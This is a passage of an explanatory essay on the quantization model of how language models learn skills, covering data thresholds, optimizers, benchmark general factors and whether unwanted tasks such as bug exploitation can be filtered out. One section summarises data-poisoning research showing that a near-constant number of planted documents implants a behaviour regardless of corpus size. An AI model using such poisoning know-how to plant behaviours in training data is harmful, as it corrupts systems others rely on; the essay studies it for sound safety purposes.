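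No one has a reliable value of α for language. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure the exponent α+1 directly in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by the corrections each would make to the model's weights, assuming that similar corrections indicate the same skill. Group sizes fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. That gives a factor of 17 for a skill ten times further along, with a range of 11 to 28 even if the uncertainty is only 0.2.

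In practice, a developer could calculate the factor without the ranks by dividing the threshold by the number of examples already in the data. But someone has to recognise those examples, which is hard for a skill like spotting errors, and the threshold probably differs between skills. The calculation also assumes that the model already has the skill's prerequisites.

### What a full network gives up

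If the network has no spare capacity, the new quantum has to replace an old one. A network with room for n quanta will hold quantum k only if it is needed more often in training than quantum n. This means raising the skill's share of the training data by the same factor, (k/n)^(α+1), and quantum k then replaces quantum n. For the network with 100 quanta, with α at 0.4 and a loss of 1 bit wherever a missing quantum is needed, replacing quantum 100 with quantum 1,000 raises the mean loss on ordinary text by about 0.0005 bits, or 0.4%.

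Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition in a setting where a network can learn part of a task. They mixed 32 artificial regression tasks, which involve predicting numbers from other numbers. Each task has many features, some more important to the answer than others. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. A rare feature can permanently displace a common one only if its utility is higher than that of the lowest-utility feature the network has kept.

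A feature just below that threshold is lost rather than partly kept. The network moves towards it whenever an example appears, but the common tasks overwrite the change before the next example arrives. Huang and colleagues describe this as an update-and-forget loop. Under their analysis, a developer who supplies half the examples a small model needs may therefore gain no lasting skill. A wider network already has nearly all the features the common tasks need, so the corrections from those tasks become too weak to overwrite the rare feature.

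They then looked for the same effect in language models, using the training pipeline of the open OLMo models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted examples of two invented tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. One task was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The examples appeared at rates from roughly a thousand per batch down to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples than smaller models needed, and they also solved examples that were not in the training data.

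Every network in the artificial setting was large enough to represent any single task, so the small ones failed because of the other data they were trained on. Huang and colleagues conclude that raising a task's frequency in the data might teach it more efficiently than building a larger model would. They tested this only in models of up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks much simpler than any with commercial value.

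### A number of examples or a share of them

When data are the limit, only the number of examples of a skill matters, so adding unrelated text doesn't affect whether the model learns a skill with 1,000 examples. The same is true if the model reads its data once and the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, since the model then learns each quantum after seeing the same number of examples of it. When capacity is the limit, the skill's share of the data matters, and unrelated text pushes the skill down the list if that text uses other skills more often.

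The clearest evidence that adding a skill takes a roughly fixed number of examples, rather than a fixed share of the data, comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to implant a behaviour stayed nearly constant, although their share of the text fell about fortyfold from the smallest dataset to the largest. Most earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. A larger corpus therefore protects less against unwanted text than its size suggests, and by the same reasoning a developer may not have to write more examples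 of a wanted skill each time the corpus grows.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that it tested only simple, low-stakes behaviours in one experimental setup. The main experiments also increased model size and data together. Larger models have less interference between tasks, which could have compensated for the planted documents being a smaller share of the data. Training one small model on datasets of many sizes would be a harder test of the threshold rule.

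Huang and colleagues came closer to such a test by holding the number and share of examples constant and changing only the spacing. They inserted one example in every batch, or ten examples in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large ones raised the loss on the task. In their artificial setting, larger gaps hurt small networks far more than large networks. The quantization model has no term for spacing. A developer with a limited stock of examples should probably spread them through training.

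### How often a fact has to appear

Facts are the easiest skills to count, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured how recall depends on how often a fact appears in training. It inserted invented facts into the training text of 360-million-parameter models and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

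Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found near-perfect recall after 1,000 exposures in an artificial setup with a fixed document structure and many repetitions. Studies of natural text report much slower learning. Part of the difference may be a counting error, because those studies often count mentions of a person or place, and many mentions don't state the fact in question.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar relation in OLMo for facts that occur naturally. The probability of correct recall rose about linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and this pattern appeared early in training and grew stronger. So frequency determines most of what a model recalls, as the theory requires. The gradual rise could mean that each exposure helps a little, or that each fact has its own threshold and averaging over many facts smooths out the jumps.

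A model can also lose a fact with more training. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how recall changes with the number of times the model has encountered a fact, instead of looking for a single point at which the model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forgot some facts that occur more than a thousand times and learned some that occur ten times or fewer. A developer who adds a fact by repeating it should therefore plan for hundreds of clear statements of it, and test the finished model as well as the checkpoint where the model first recalled the fact.

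### A rare skill that arrived early

So far the order of learning has followed frequency, apart from some noise. But learning time also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, and *Physics of Skill Learning* shows how much. Ziming Liu, Michaud and their colleagues trained a small network on two independent parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rare problem took only about twice as long to learn, though it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made quick progress on the rare problem only after finishing the common one, which they call the Domino effect.

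Plain gradient descent would behave differently. It changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change to that weight would alter the loss. A skill that is ten times rarer contributes a gradient one tenth as large, so the network learns it ten times more slowly. SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same fixed amount. Developers train most language models with some form of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so small gradients can still produce large steps.

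Liu and colleagues built the Geometry model to see why this creates a queue. It treats the network's weights as a point in a high-dimensional space and each skill as a direction in that space. The network's level at a skill is the distance the point has moved in that direction. A common skill has a larger gradient than a rare one for nearly every weight, so under SignGD it determines the sign of nearly every update. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient disappears and the rare skill determines the signs. The steps stay the same size, so the network now learns the rare skill at full speed. In simulations with two skills, the rare skill took at most about twice as long as the common one under SignGD, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent the time grew in proportion to rarity, and Adam fell between the two.

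The Resource model drops the geometry and treats the weights as a pool that skills compete for. If p_i is the frequency of skill i and u_i is the part of it that the network has not yet learned, the skill's share of the pool is

p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

where N_0 stands for resources lost to noise. Common skills take most of the pool at first and release it as the network learns them. The Domino model is the extreme case in which nothing is lost and each skill is far more common than the next. The network then learns one skill at a time, and each takes equally long.

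These models predict different rates at which loss falls with training. In the Domino model, the time needed to learn quantum n is proportional to n, rather than to n^(α+1) as in the quantization model, and the loss falls as the number of steps to the power −α. When α is 0.4, the exponent (ignoring the sign) is 0.40 in the Domino model and 0.29 in the quantization model. The exponent measured in the sparse parity experiment was about 0.45, which is closer to the Domino model's prediction. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with several settings of Adam, and the settings that performed best mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

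For a developer, this means that waiting for scale takes fewer extra training steps than the table implies. With α at 0.4, a skill ten times further down the queue takes 25 times as many steps to learn under the quantization model, but only ten times as many under the Domino model. The factor by which a developer must increase a skill's examples to move it up the queue is the same under both models, because frequency decides a skill's place. For the skill at place k to be learned at the same time as the one at place n, it has to become as common. Real optimizers also don't learn skills strictly in order of frequency. When Liu and colleagues simulated the Lion optimizer, it left some common skills unlearned and learned some rarer ones.

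They also tried to teach rare skills earlier without identifying them. While training a small version of GPT-2 for 10,000 steps, they gave more weight to tokens the model predicted badly, since rare skills should have high losses. Doing this for the first 2,000 steps sped up training the most, and continuing longer reduced the benefit or slowed training down. They suspect that unpredictable tokens, which always have a high loss, took up more and more of the extra weight. Upweighting high-loss tokens is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which examples use the skill.

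### Common skills that are hard to learn

Some skills come late for a reason unrelated to frequency. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network had to compute three parities on every input, so all three were equally common. Two involved two bits each, and the third involved four other bits. The network learned the four-bit parity much later. To reproduce this in the Resource model, Liu and colleagues had to set the four-bit problem's frequency to 0.0045, although its real frequency was 1, like that of the others. This value matched only the first 2,000 steps, after which they had to raise it to 0.08.

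They attribute this to the small gradients that parity problems produce at the start of training, which grow once the network is close to a solution. Learning time rises exponentially with the number of bits. If such a skill is already in every example, a developer can't make it more frequent. The developer could use easier versions of the problem or a different kind of training, but the multiplication factor does not apply.

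In the quantization model, a skill's place in the Q Sequence doesn't depend on how hard it is to learn. Michaud conceded in 2026 that some mechanisms are often useful but hard to learn, and guessed that reinforcement learning adds these. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training rewards good results to make successful attempts more likely. The guess may be right partly because training on ordinary text rarely penalises a missing mechanism much. A model that can't carry out a long calculation still predicts most of the words around it, whereas a reward for the right answer can depend entirely on the calculation. But a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so it probably needs some trace of the skill beforehand.

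The gap in exploits between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is consistent with this picture but doesn't confirm it, since exploitation may be a hard mechanism that needs its own training.

### Frequency in reinforcement learning

Even if reinforcement learning does add hard skills, the frequency of a situation still seems to affect how well a network handles it. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions followed a power law. The networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and are much harder for a conventional solver to evaluate. Frequency therefore mattered more than difficulty as the solver measures it. The loss also rose smoothly with frequency rank rather than in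 a single step at the last learned quantum. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because board positions are not independent quanta, so the study tests the theory only indirectly.

A developer can therefore partly control what reinforcement learning teaches by choosing the situations in which the model practises. Neumann and Gros cite Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained a network on annotated chess positions from human games. The network did better on chess puzzles when they sampled all positions equally instead of as often as people reach them. That training was supervised, with the answers supplied, but someone who wants a model to practise finding rare errors can make the same choice.

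In the study's other games, Oware and Checkers, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Players remove pieces in these games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common despite being easy to play. In Oware, Neumann and Gros found that the larger networks judged end positions better and openings worse, and that the largest network had first learned the openings and then partly forgotten them. They hypothesize that the network retains the end positions because their value barely changes as its play improves, while the value of an opening keeps changing. Removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem.

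The quantization model does not predict such forgetting, since a larger network should keep every quantum a smaller one has. Language models trained on a fixed corpus may be less prone to it, because the correct next word in a text doesn't change during training. In reinforcement learning, however, a model's own behaviour affects which situations it meets and how much reward it can expect from them. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to add error-spotting early should afterwards retest the model's older skills, including the common ones that the theory treats as safe.

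## Why independent skills still improve together

New language models tend to get better at coding, mathematics and general knowledge at the same time. Under the quantization model's second hypothesis, networks trained on the same data learn the same quanta in the same order, so the number of quanta a network has learned, n, determines its score on every task. Skills can therefore improve together as n grows without supporting one another. If each skill did support the others, a developer could not remove one without damaging the rest.

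A network fails a task that uses quantum 40 if n is below 40 and passes it otherwise, so its score can rise as n grows but never fall. The same is true of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), even if its questions use many different quanta, because each newly learned quantum either adds correct answers or leaves the score unchanged.

Two scores that can only rise with n cannot have a negative covariance. To see why, call the scores s₁ and s₂ and pick any two networks, with n and n′ quanta. The network with more quanta does at least as well on both tasks, so the product

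(s₁(n) − s₁(n′)) × (s₂(n) − s₂(n′))

is zero or positive. The covariance is half the average of this product over all pairs of networks, so it can't be negative either, and it is positive if at least one pair of networks differs on both tasks. The argument needs only a common order of learning. The skills can be completely independent.

### Three tasks and four models

Suppose three tasks use quanta 5, 40 and 200 respectively, and none of these quanta helps with any other. A developer trains four models on the same kind of data at different scales, and they learn 3, 20, 100 and 500 quanta. A model scores 1 on a task if it can do it.

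| Quanta learned (n) | Task using quantum 5 | Task using quantum 40 | Task using quantum 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500, with quantum 40 deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Across the first four rows, the second task has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.33 with each other. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance across models, gives a component with positive weights on all three tasks that accounts for two thirds of the variance. A researcher who saw only these scores would report a strong general factor, meaning one score that predicts most of the others.

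The last row shows the largest model without quantum 40. It fails the second task, but its other two scores are unchanged. If the deletion frees room for quantum 501, that doesn't affect these scores, because none of the three tasks uses it. On a longer leaderboard with 25 models of each size, deleting the quantum from one model would change no correlation by more than 0.04.

A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that skills are inseparable, because it describes how different models compare, not what happens inside one model when one skill changes. The filtering experiments tested separability more directly by withholding one subject and keeping the training procedure the same. The order in which skills appear doesn't show whether they are separable either. Training checkpoints suggest that a simple skill can appear before a skill built from it, but this may be only because text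 uses the simple skill more often.

Psychologists have long argued about a similar question. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Several theories accept the pattern but deny that a single capacity causes it. Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they sample overlapping processes. The nearest equivalent here would be quanta shared between tasks. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop. A general factor appears in the three-task example even though it has neither overlap nor mutual help.

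### What would break the single order

The number n is enough to compare models' skills only if the models all share a Q Sequence. Commercial models probably don't, because their developers train them on different text. Suppose two developers use the same amount of data, but code makes up 10% of one corpus and 20% of the other. If data limits learning and α is 0.4, the threshold calculation gives the second model 1.64 times as many coding quanta as the first and about 8% fewer of all the others. The second model is then better at coding but worse at mathematics, so n alone can't describe the difference.

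When one model beats another on one benchmark but loses to it on a different one, the reversal is the clearest sign of a second dimension. Among models that share one Q Sequence, such a reversal can come only from noise in the tests.

Architecture and optimizers can also change the order in which a model learns skills, as when the Lion optimizer skipped some common skills in a simulation. Post-training probably changes the order more. In this phase, developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or have it practise particular tasks, which can add skills that ordinary text rarely uses.

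The second dimension may still be hard to see in a table of scores. If the largest model in a comparison trained on a thousand times as much data as the smallest, the same calculation gives it about 139 times as many quanta of every kind, while doubling the share of code multiplies the coding quanta by only 1.64. Scale should therefore dominate comparisons across several generations of models, and differences in training data should be easier to see among models of similar size and age.

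### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Several teams have counted the dimensions in tables of real benchmark scores. Some use principal component analysis, and others use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark. They often choose the number of dimensions with parallel analysis, which keeps only those that explain more variation than the corresponding dimensions in random data of the same shape.

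*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which runs the same tests on every model. A configuration is a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores, 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used Artificial Analysis data, so the two results are not independent.

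Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, covered by far the most models, all open, and studied the separate subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

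| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the first dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About 50% | 1, and a borderline second |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 72% of the variance the subtasks share | 5 |

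One large dimension appears in every row, as the theory predicts. In human test scores, according to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance. Zhu also found that a single number, the average of the other eleven benchmarks, predicted 77% of the variance in a held-out benchmark of professional or agentic work. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to decision trees.

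The number of smaller dimensions is much less certain. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor and finds up to three dimensions above the random level. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight dimensions from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping dimensions as on the data.

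Counting dimensions is also unreliable because scores don't rise in a straight line with n. In the three-task example, one number determines every score, yet a third of the variance lies outside the first component because the scores jump at different values of n. When Kearns rescaled his scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped rise of accuracy with model size, the dominant factor split into two of similar weight, with about 41% and 37% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets the original factor as a stand-in for model size, but it split in the same way when his equations left size out, so the rescaling seems to have caused the split.

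Rank correlation avoids the problem because it only compares the order in which two benchmarks place the models. If there were a single Q Sequence, and the benchmarks were precise and produced no ties, it would be exactly 1. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks in its collection, using a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. Noisy tests could account for much of the shortfall, but they would not obviously explain why benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, agreed more closely (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68). That gap is small, but it is what one would expect if developers differed in how much they focused on each category.

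### Comparing models of similar size and age

If scale makes scores rise together, the correlations between them should weaken once researchers control for scale. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

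Kearns fitted a curve of score against parameter count for each subtask and correlated the residuals. This lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu corrected for release date instead, because developers rarely publish the size of leading models. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, which includes zero. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

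The correlations weakened but did not vanish, and the cause of the remaining correlation is unclear. It could come from skills that support each other, or from differences in n that size and date don't capture, since two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. In Kearns's data, parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in a subtask, so the unmeasured differences in n could be large.

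Krakauer divided the models by period instead. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning, it explained 64%. This fits the idea that post-training changes the order of skills, but the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as descriptive. He also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge with scores only for later models, which fits the same idea.

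### A second dimension that resembles Claude

In the Epoch AI analysis, the borderline second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Anthropic has concentrated on coding by agents (models that act on their own over many steps), so the component seems to reflect a developer's choices. This kind of reversal could not happen if all models followed a single Q Sequence.

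Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

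In the quantization model, skills are as separate as in the contingent world, but a larger training run adds all of them, as in the deep world. Epoch AI suggests testing a model on something unusual that it did not see in training, to see whether the score follows the general dimension. A positive result would count against the contingent world, but the quantization model would predict it too, provided that ordinary text uses the necessary quanta often enough. To tell the deep world from the quantization model, a researcher would have to remove one skill from a model and measure its other skills.

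The same ambiguity affects the gap in exploits between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic may have caused it by withholding cyber-focused training from Opus 5. But the gap could also appear if both models learned quanta in the same order, Mythos 5 learned more of them, and most of the quanta needed for exploits were among the extra ones. Better evidence that the withheld training caused the gap would be Opus 5 scoring higher than Mythos 5 on general tests but lower on exploits.

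## Tasks that need one quantum and tasks that need many

Every task in the last example was monogenic, meaning it depended on a single quantum, so when the largest model lost quantum 40, it failed only the task that used that quantum. A developer can exclude a monogenic task by withholding the examples of its quantum, which harms only those other tasks that use the same quantum.

The developer could also forecast when a future model will gain the task. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help prediction in the training corpus. Dividing the threshold τ by that frequency gives the amount of training data the model needs. A developer who overestimates the frequency threefold will expect the skill after a third of the required data. If network size is the limit, the forecast depends on the quantum's rank instead. Rank changes more slowly than frequency, so at α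 = 0.4 the same mistake makes the estimated size too small by a factor of only 2.2.

Few tasks that people care about are likely to be monogenic. To write working code, a model has to understand the request, produce valid syntax, recall the right library functions and keep track of variables, and each of these probably takes many quanta. A program also runs to hundreds of tokens. Even if each token depended on only one quantum, the program would need all the quanta its tokens use, and the loss curves of individual tokens suggest that most tokens depend on several.

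### Additive and all-or-nothing tasks

A polygenic task depends on several quanta and can be additive or all-or-nothing. In an additive task, each quantum improves the result a little. Michaud and colleagues mean this kind when they call a token polygenic. For example, a model predicting the next word of a physics lecture might use grammar to narrow the choice to nouns and knowledge of physics to narrow it further. In an all-or-nothing task, the result is right only if the network has every quantum the task needs. Multi-step problems are closer to this kind, since one wrong step in a long calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

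Write q_j = 1 if the network has learned quantum j of the task, and 0 if it hasn't. For a task with m quanta, the scores are

additive: w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + … + w_m q_m

all-or-nothing: q_1 × q_2 × … × q_m

where the weights w_j add up to 1.

The two kinds of task improve very differently with scale. Suppose a task uses the quanta at ranks 5, 40, 200 and 1,000, with equal weights. If the task is additive, a network that has learned the first 20 quanta scores 25%, one that has learned 100 scores 50%, one that has learned 500 scores 75% and one that has learned 2,000 scores 100%. When data are the limit and α is 0.4, learning the last of the task's four quanta takes about 1,700 times as much data as learning the first. If the task is all-or-nothing, the score stays at zero until the network learns quantum 1,000, then jumps to 100%.

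Michaud and colleagues use the positions of quanta in the Q Sequence to explain why some benchmark tasks improve steadily with scale while others improve suddenly. In their account, a task improves steadily if its quanta are spread widely along the sequence, and suddenly if it is monogenic (depends on one quantum) or its quanta lie close together. An all-or-nothing task can improve suddenly even when its quanta are far apart, so a sudden jump doesn't show that a task depends on one quantum. To forecast an all-or-nothing task, a developer needs to know the frequency of its rarest quantum, not just how often the whole task appears in the data.

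All-or-nothing tasks also produce sharp curves when the underlying skills improve gradually. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in diffusion models, which generate images. The researchers trained models on some of the eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), then asked for the others. The ability to draw a missing combination appeared suddenly, and it came later for combinations that differed in more attributes from those in training. Part of the suddenness comes from the accuracy measure, which multiplies the probabilities that shape, colour and size are each correct.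 The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models.

### Shared and private quanta

Whether a developer can exclude a task depends on which other tasks use its quanta. A quantum is shared if other wanted tasks also use it, and private if only the target task does. Geneticists use the word pleiotropy for one gene affecting several traits. Michaud and colleagues give cystic fibrosis as an example of a monogenic trait, but it also involves pleiotropy, because the one faulty gene harms the lungs, the pancreas and the sweat glands.

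The table shows an invented example with three all-or-nothing tasks and six quanta. Real quanta would probably be much narrower. The developer wants to remove the target task, exploiting a bug, and keep the other two.

| Quantum | Exploit a bug (target) | Repair a bug | Explain a bug | Tasks that fail without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Finding the bug | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
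| Writing code | Yes | Yes | No | Exploit, repair |
| Taking control of a program's memory | Yes | No | No | Exploit |
| Testing a fix | No | Yes | No | Repair |
| Writing clear prose | No | No | Yes | Explain |

Only deleting the memory-control quantum disables the target without disabling other tasks. If the developer also wanted the model to diagnose crashes, and that task used the same quantum, every possible deletion would disable something the developer wanted, even though the target would still need the same four quanta. A monogenic target that used only the quantum for reading code could not be excluded without disabling the other tasks that use it.

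If the three tasks were additive with equal weights, deleting memory control would leave the target task at 75% of its full score. To bring the target to zero, the developer would have to delete all four of its quanta, which would cut repairing to 25% and explaining to 33%.

A private quantum helps only on text that involves the target task, so it can't be more common than that text. If the task is rare in the training data, its private quanta are rare too, and rare quanta are the easiest to withhold by filtering that data.

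But if the developer withholds a single quantum of an all-or-nothing task, the model still learns the others. Someone who retrains the model on enough examples of the missing quantum gets the whole task back. A person or program that can do the missing step could also complete the task with the model's help.

### How likely a private quantum is

Suppose that other wanted tasks use each quantum of the target with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that they use all m quanta is 0.9^m, so the probability that the target has at least one private quantum is

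1 − 0.9^m

If each quantum a task needs independently has a 10% chance of being private, meaning that no other task needs it, the chance that the task has at least one private quantum is 10% for a monogenic task (one that needs a single quantum), 41% for a task with 5 quanta and 88% for a task with 20. Leaving out one private quantum is enough to exclude an all-or-nothing task, so such a task is easier to exclude the more quanta it needs.

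Having more quanta doesn't make an additive task easier to remove selectively. On average a tenth of the target's quanta are private, whether it has 5 or 200, so if the weights are equal, deleting every private quantum removes about a tenth of the skill. The private share could be larger by chance, but with 20 quanta the probability that at least half are private is less than one in 100,000.

The kind of task therefore matters for safety. A multiple-choice test of hazardous biology is roughly additive, because each fact helps with its own questions. Making a weapon is probably closer to all-or-nothing, since a failure at any stage can ruin the result. A model that loses only a tenth of its score on the test might have lost the ability to do a step that making a weapon requires, or it might have lost nothing important.

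The figure of 0.9 is an illustration, and it depends on how many other tasks the developer wants to keep. Suppose each wanted task uses any given quantum with probability 1%. With 230 wanted tasks, the probability that at least one of them uses it is about 0.9. With 460, it is about 0.99. The chance that a target with 20 quanta has at least one that no wanted task uses then falls from 88% to 18%. Excluding a task should therefore be much easier in a specialised model than in a general-purpose one.

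### If sharing comes in clusters

These probabilities depend on quanta being shared independently. In practice, if other tasks use one quantum of a skill, they may well use the others too. In the extreme case, other tasks use either all of the target's quanta, with probability 0.9, or none of them. The chance of finding a private quantum is then 10%, however many quanta the target has.

Between these extremes, the number of groups matters more than the number of quanta. Suppose the target's 20 quanta come in four groups of five, and each group has a one-in-ten chance of being wholly private and is otherwise wholly shared. The chance of at least one private quantum is then 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The private share of an additive task still averages a tenth, but it varies much more from task to task. Most tasks would have no private quanta, and the rest would have at least five.

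Clustering can also help a developer who is willing to give up a whole subject. If the quanta of a dangerous subject are shared mostly among tasks within that subject, deleting them all does little damage elsewhere. The experiments that filtered out medicine or hazardous biology worked roughly like this, since most of the damage to other abilities was in neighbouring subjects.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, treat skills as clustered. They labelled instructions with the skills each one requires, grouped skills that often occur together, and merged those groups into larger ones. This procedure produces a hierarchy from any data, so the hierarchy alone is not evidence of clusters. Using it to choose skill combinations for training gives better evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 4,000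 examples chosen this way scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared with 30.8 after training on 4,000 examples with randomly paired skills. This suggests that real tasks combine skills in patterns that random pairing misses, but it doesn't show how many quanta only one particular task uses.

### A theory of combined skills

Sometimes an unwanted task uses only quanta that wanted tasks also need, so only the combination is unwanted. A developer may want a model that writes persuasively and knows medicine, but not one that writes persuasive false medical advice. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a reason to expect that withholding all training text that combines the two skills would not prevent this.

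In Arora and Goyal's theory, a text is a passage of between a paragraph and a few pages, and understanding it requires k skills. Multiple-choice questions added to the text test the model's understanding. They assume that the model's errors on these questions closely follow its excess loss, which is the loss above the unavoidable uncertainty of language. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that use that skill. Competence is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model can partly learn a skill, which the quantization model doesn't allow.

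A low average loss doesn't guarantee competence at most skills, because the mistakes could all fall on texts that use the same skills. Arora and Goyal rule this out by assuming that each text uses k skills chosen independently at random. Linking every text to the skills it uses then gives a random graph. In such a graph, any large set of texts uses a broad mixture of skills, so a model's mistakes can't be heavily concentrated on many skills at once.

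If a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text uses 8 skills, Arora and Goyal's formula implies that, for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most about 31% of the texts that use that skill. This limit falls to about 24% with 16 skills per text, but with only 2 the formula gives no guarantee. Arora and Goyal conclude that more complex text should teach skills more effectively, provided the loss falls as fast on it as on simpler text.

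To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join texts two at a time. A joined text contains a mistake up to twice as often as a single one, so if the developer halves the excess loss, joined texts have about the same error rate that single texts had before. Joined texts use random pairs of skills, just as single texts use random skills, so the guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs. They assume that a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss. A model ten times larger is therefore as competent at pairs of skills as the original model is at single skills. A model a hundred times larger is equally competent at groups of four, and one a thousand times larger at groups of eight.

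Most of these combinations can't have appeared in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order, and the largest model in their example trains on only 10^13 tokens. In their theory, models therefore become competent at combinations by reaching lower loss on text in general, without training on examples of each combination.

### Excluding one combination

On these assumptions, withholding a combination of skills from training would hardly affect the model. With 10,000 equally common skills and eight per text, only about one text in 1.8 million uses a given pair. Removing those texts barely changes the loss, and the model can still learn both skills from the remaining texts, which use them in thousands of other combinations.

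However, the theorem guarantees competence on most combinations of skills, not all, so the model might not learn the withheld pair. It also covers only texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the developer has removed this pair from that distribution. Joining unrelated texts does not test whether a model can use the result of one skill as the input to another, as many multi-step problems require.

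Experiments support the general idea in some settings. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and Gupta, 2023) tested whether language models could write text that showed several randomly chosen skills at once. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the paper's calculations suggest that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training. Okawa and colleagues' diffusion models also drew combinations that were missing from their training data.

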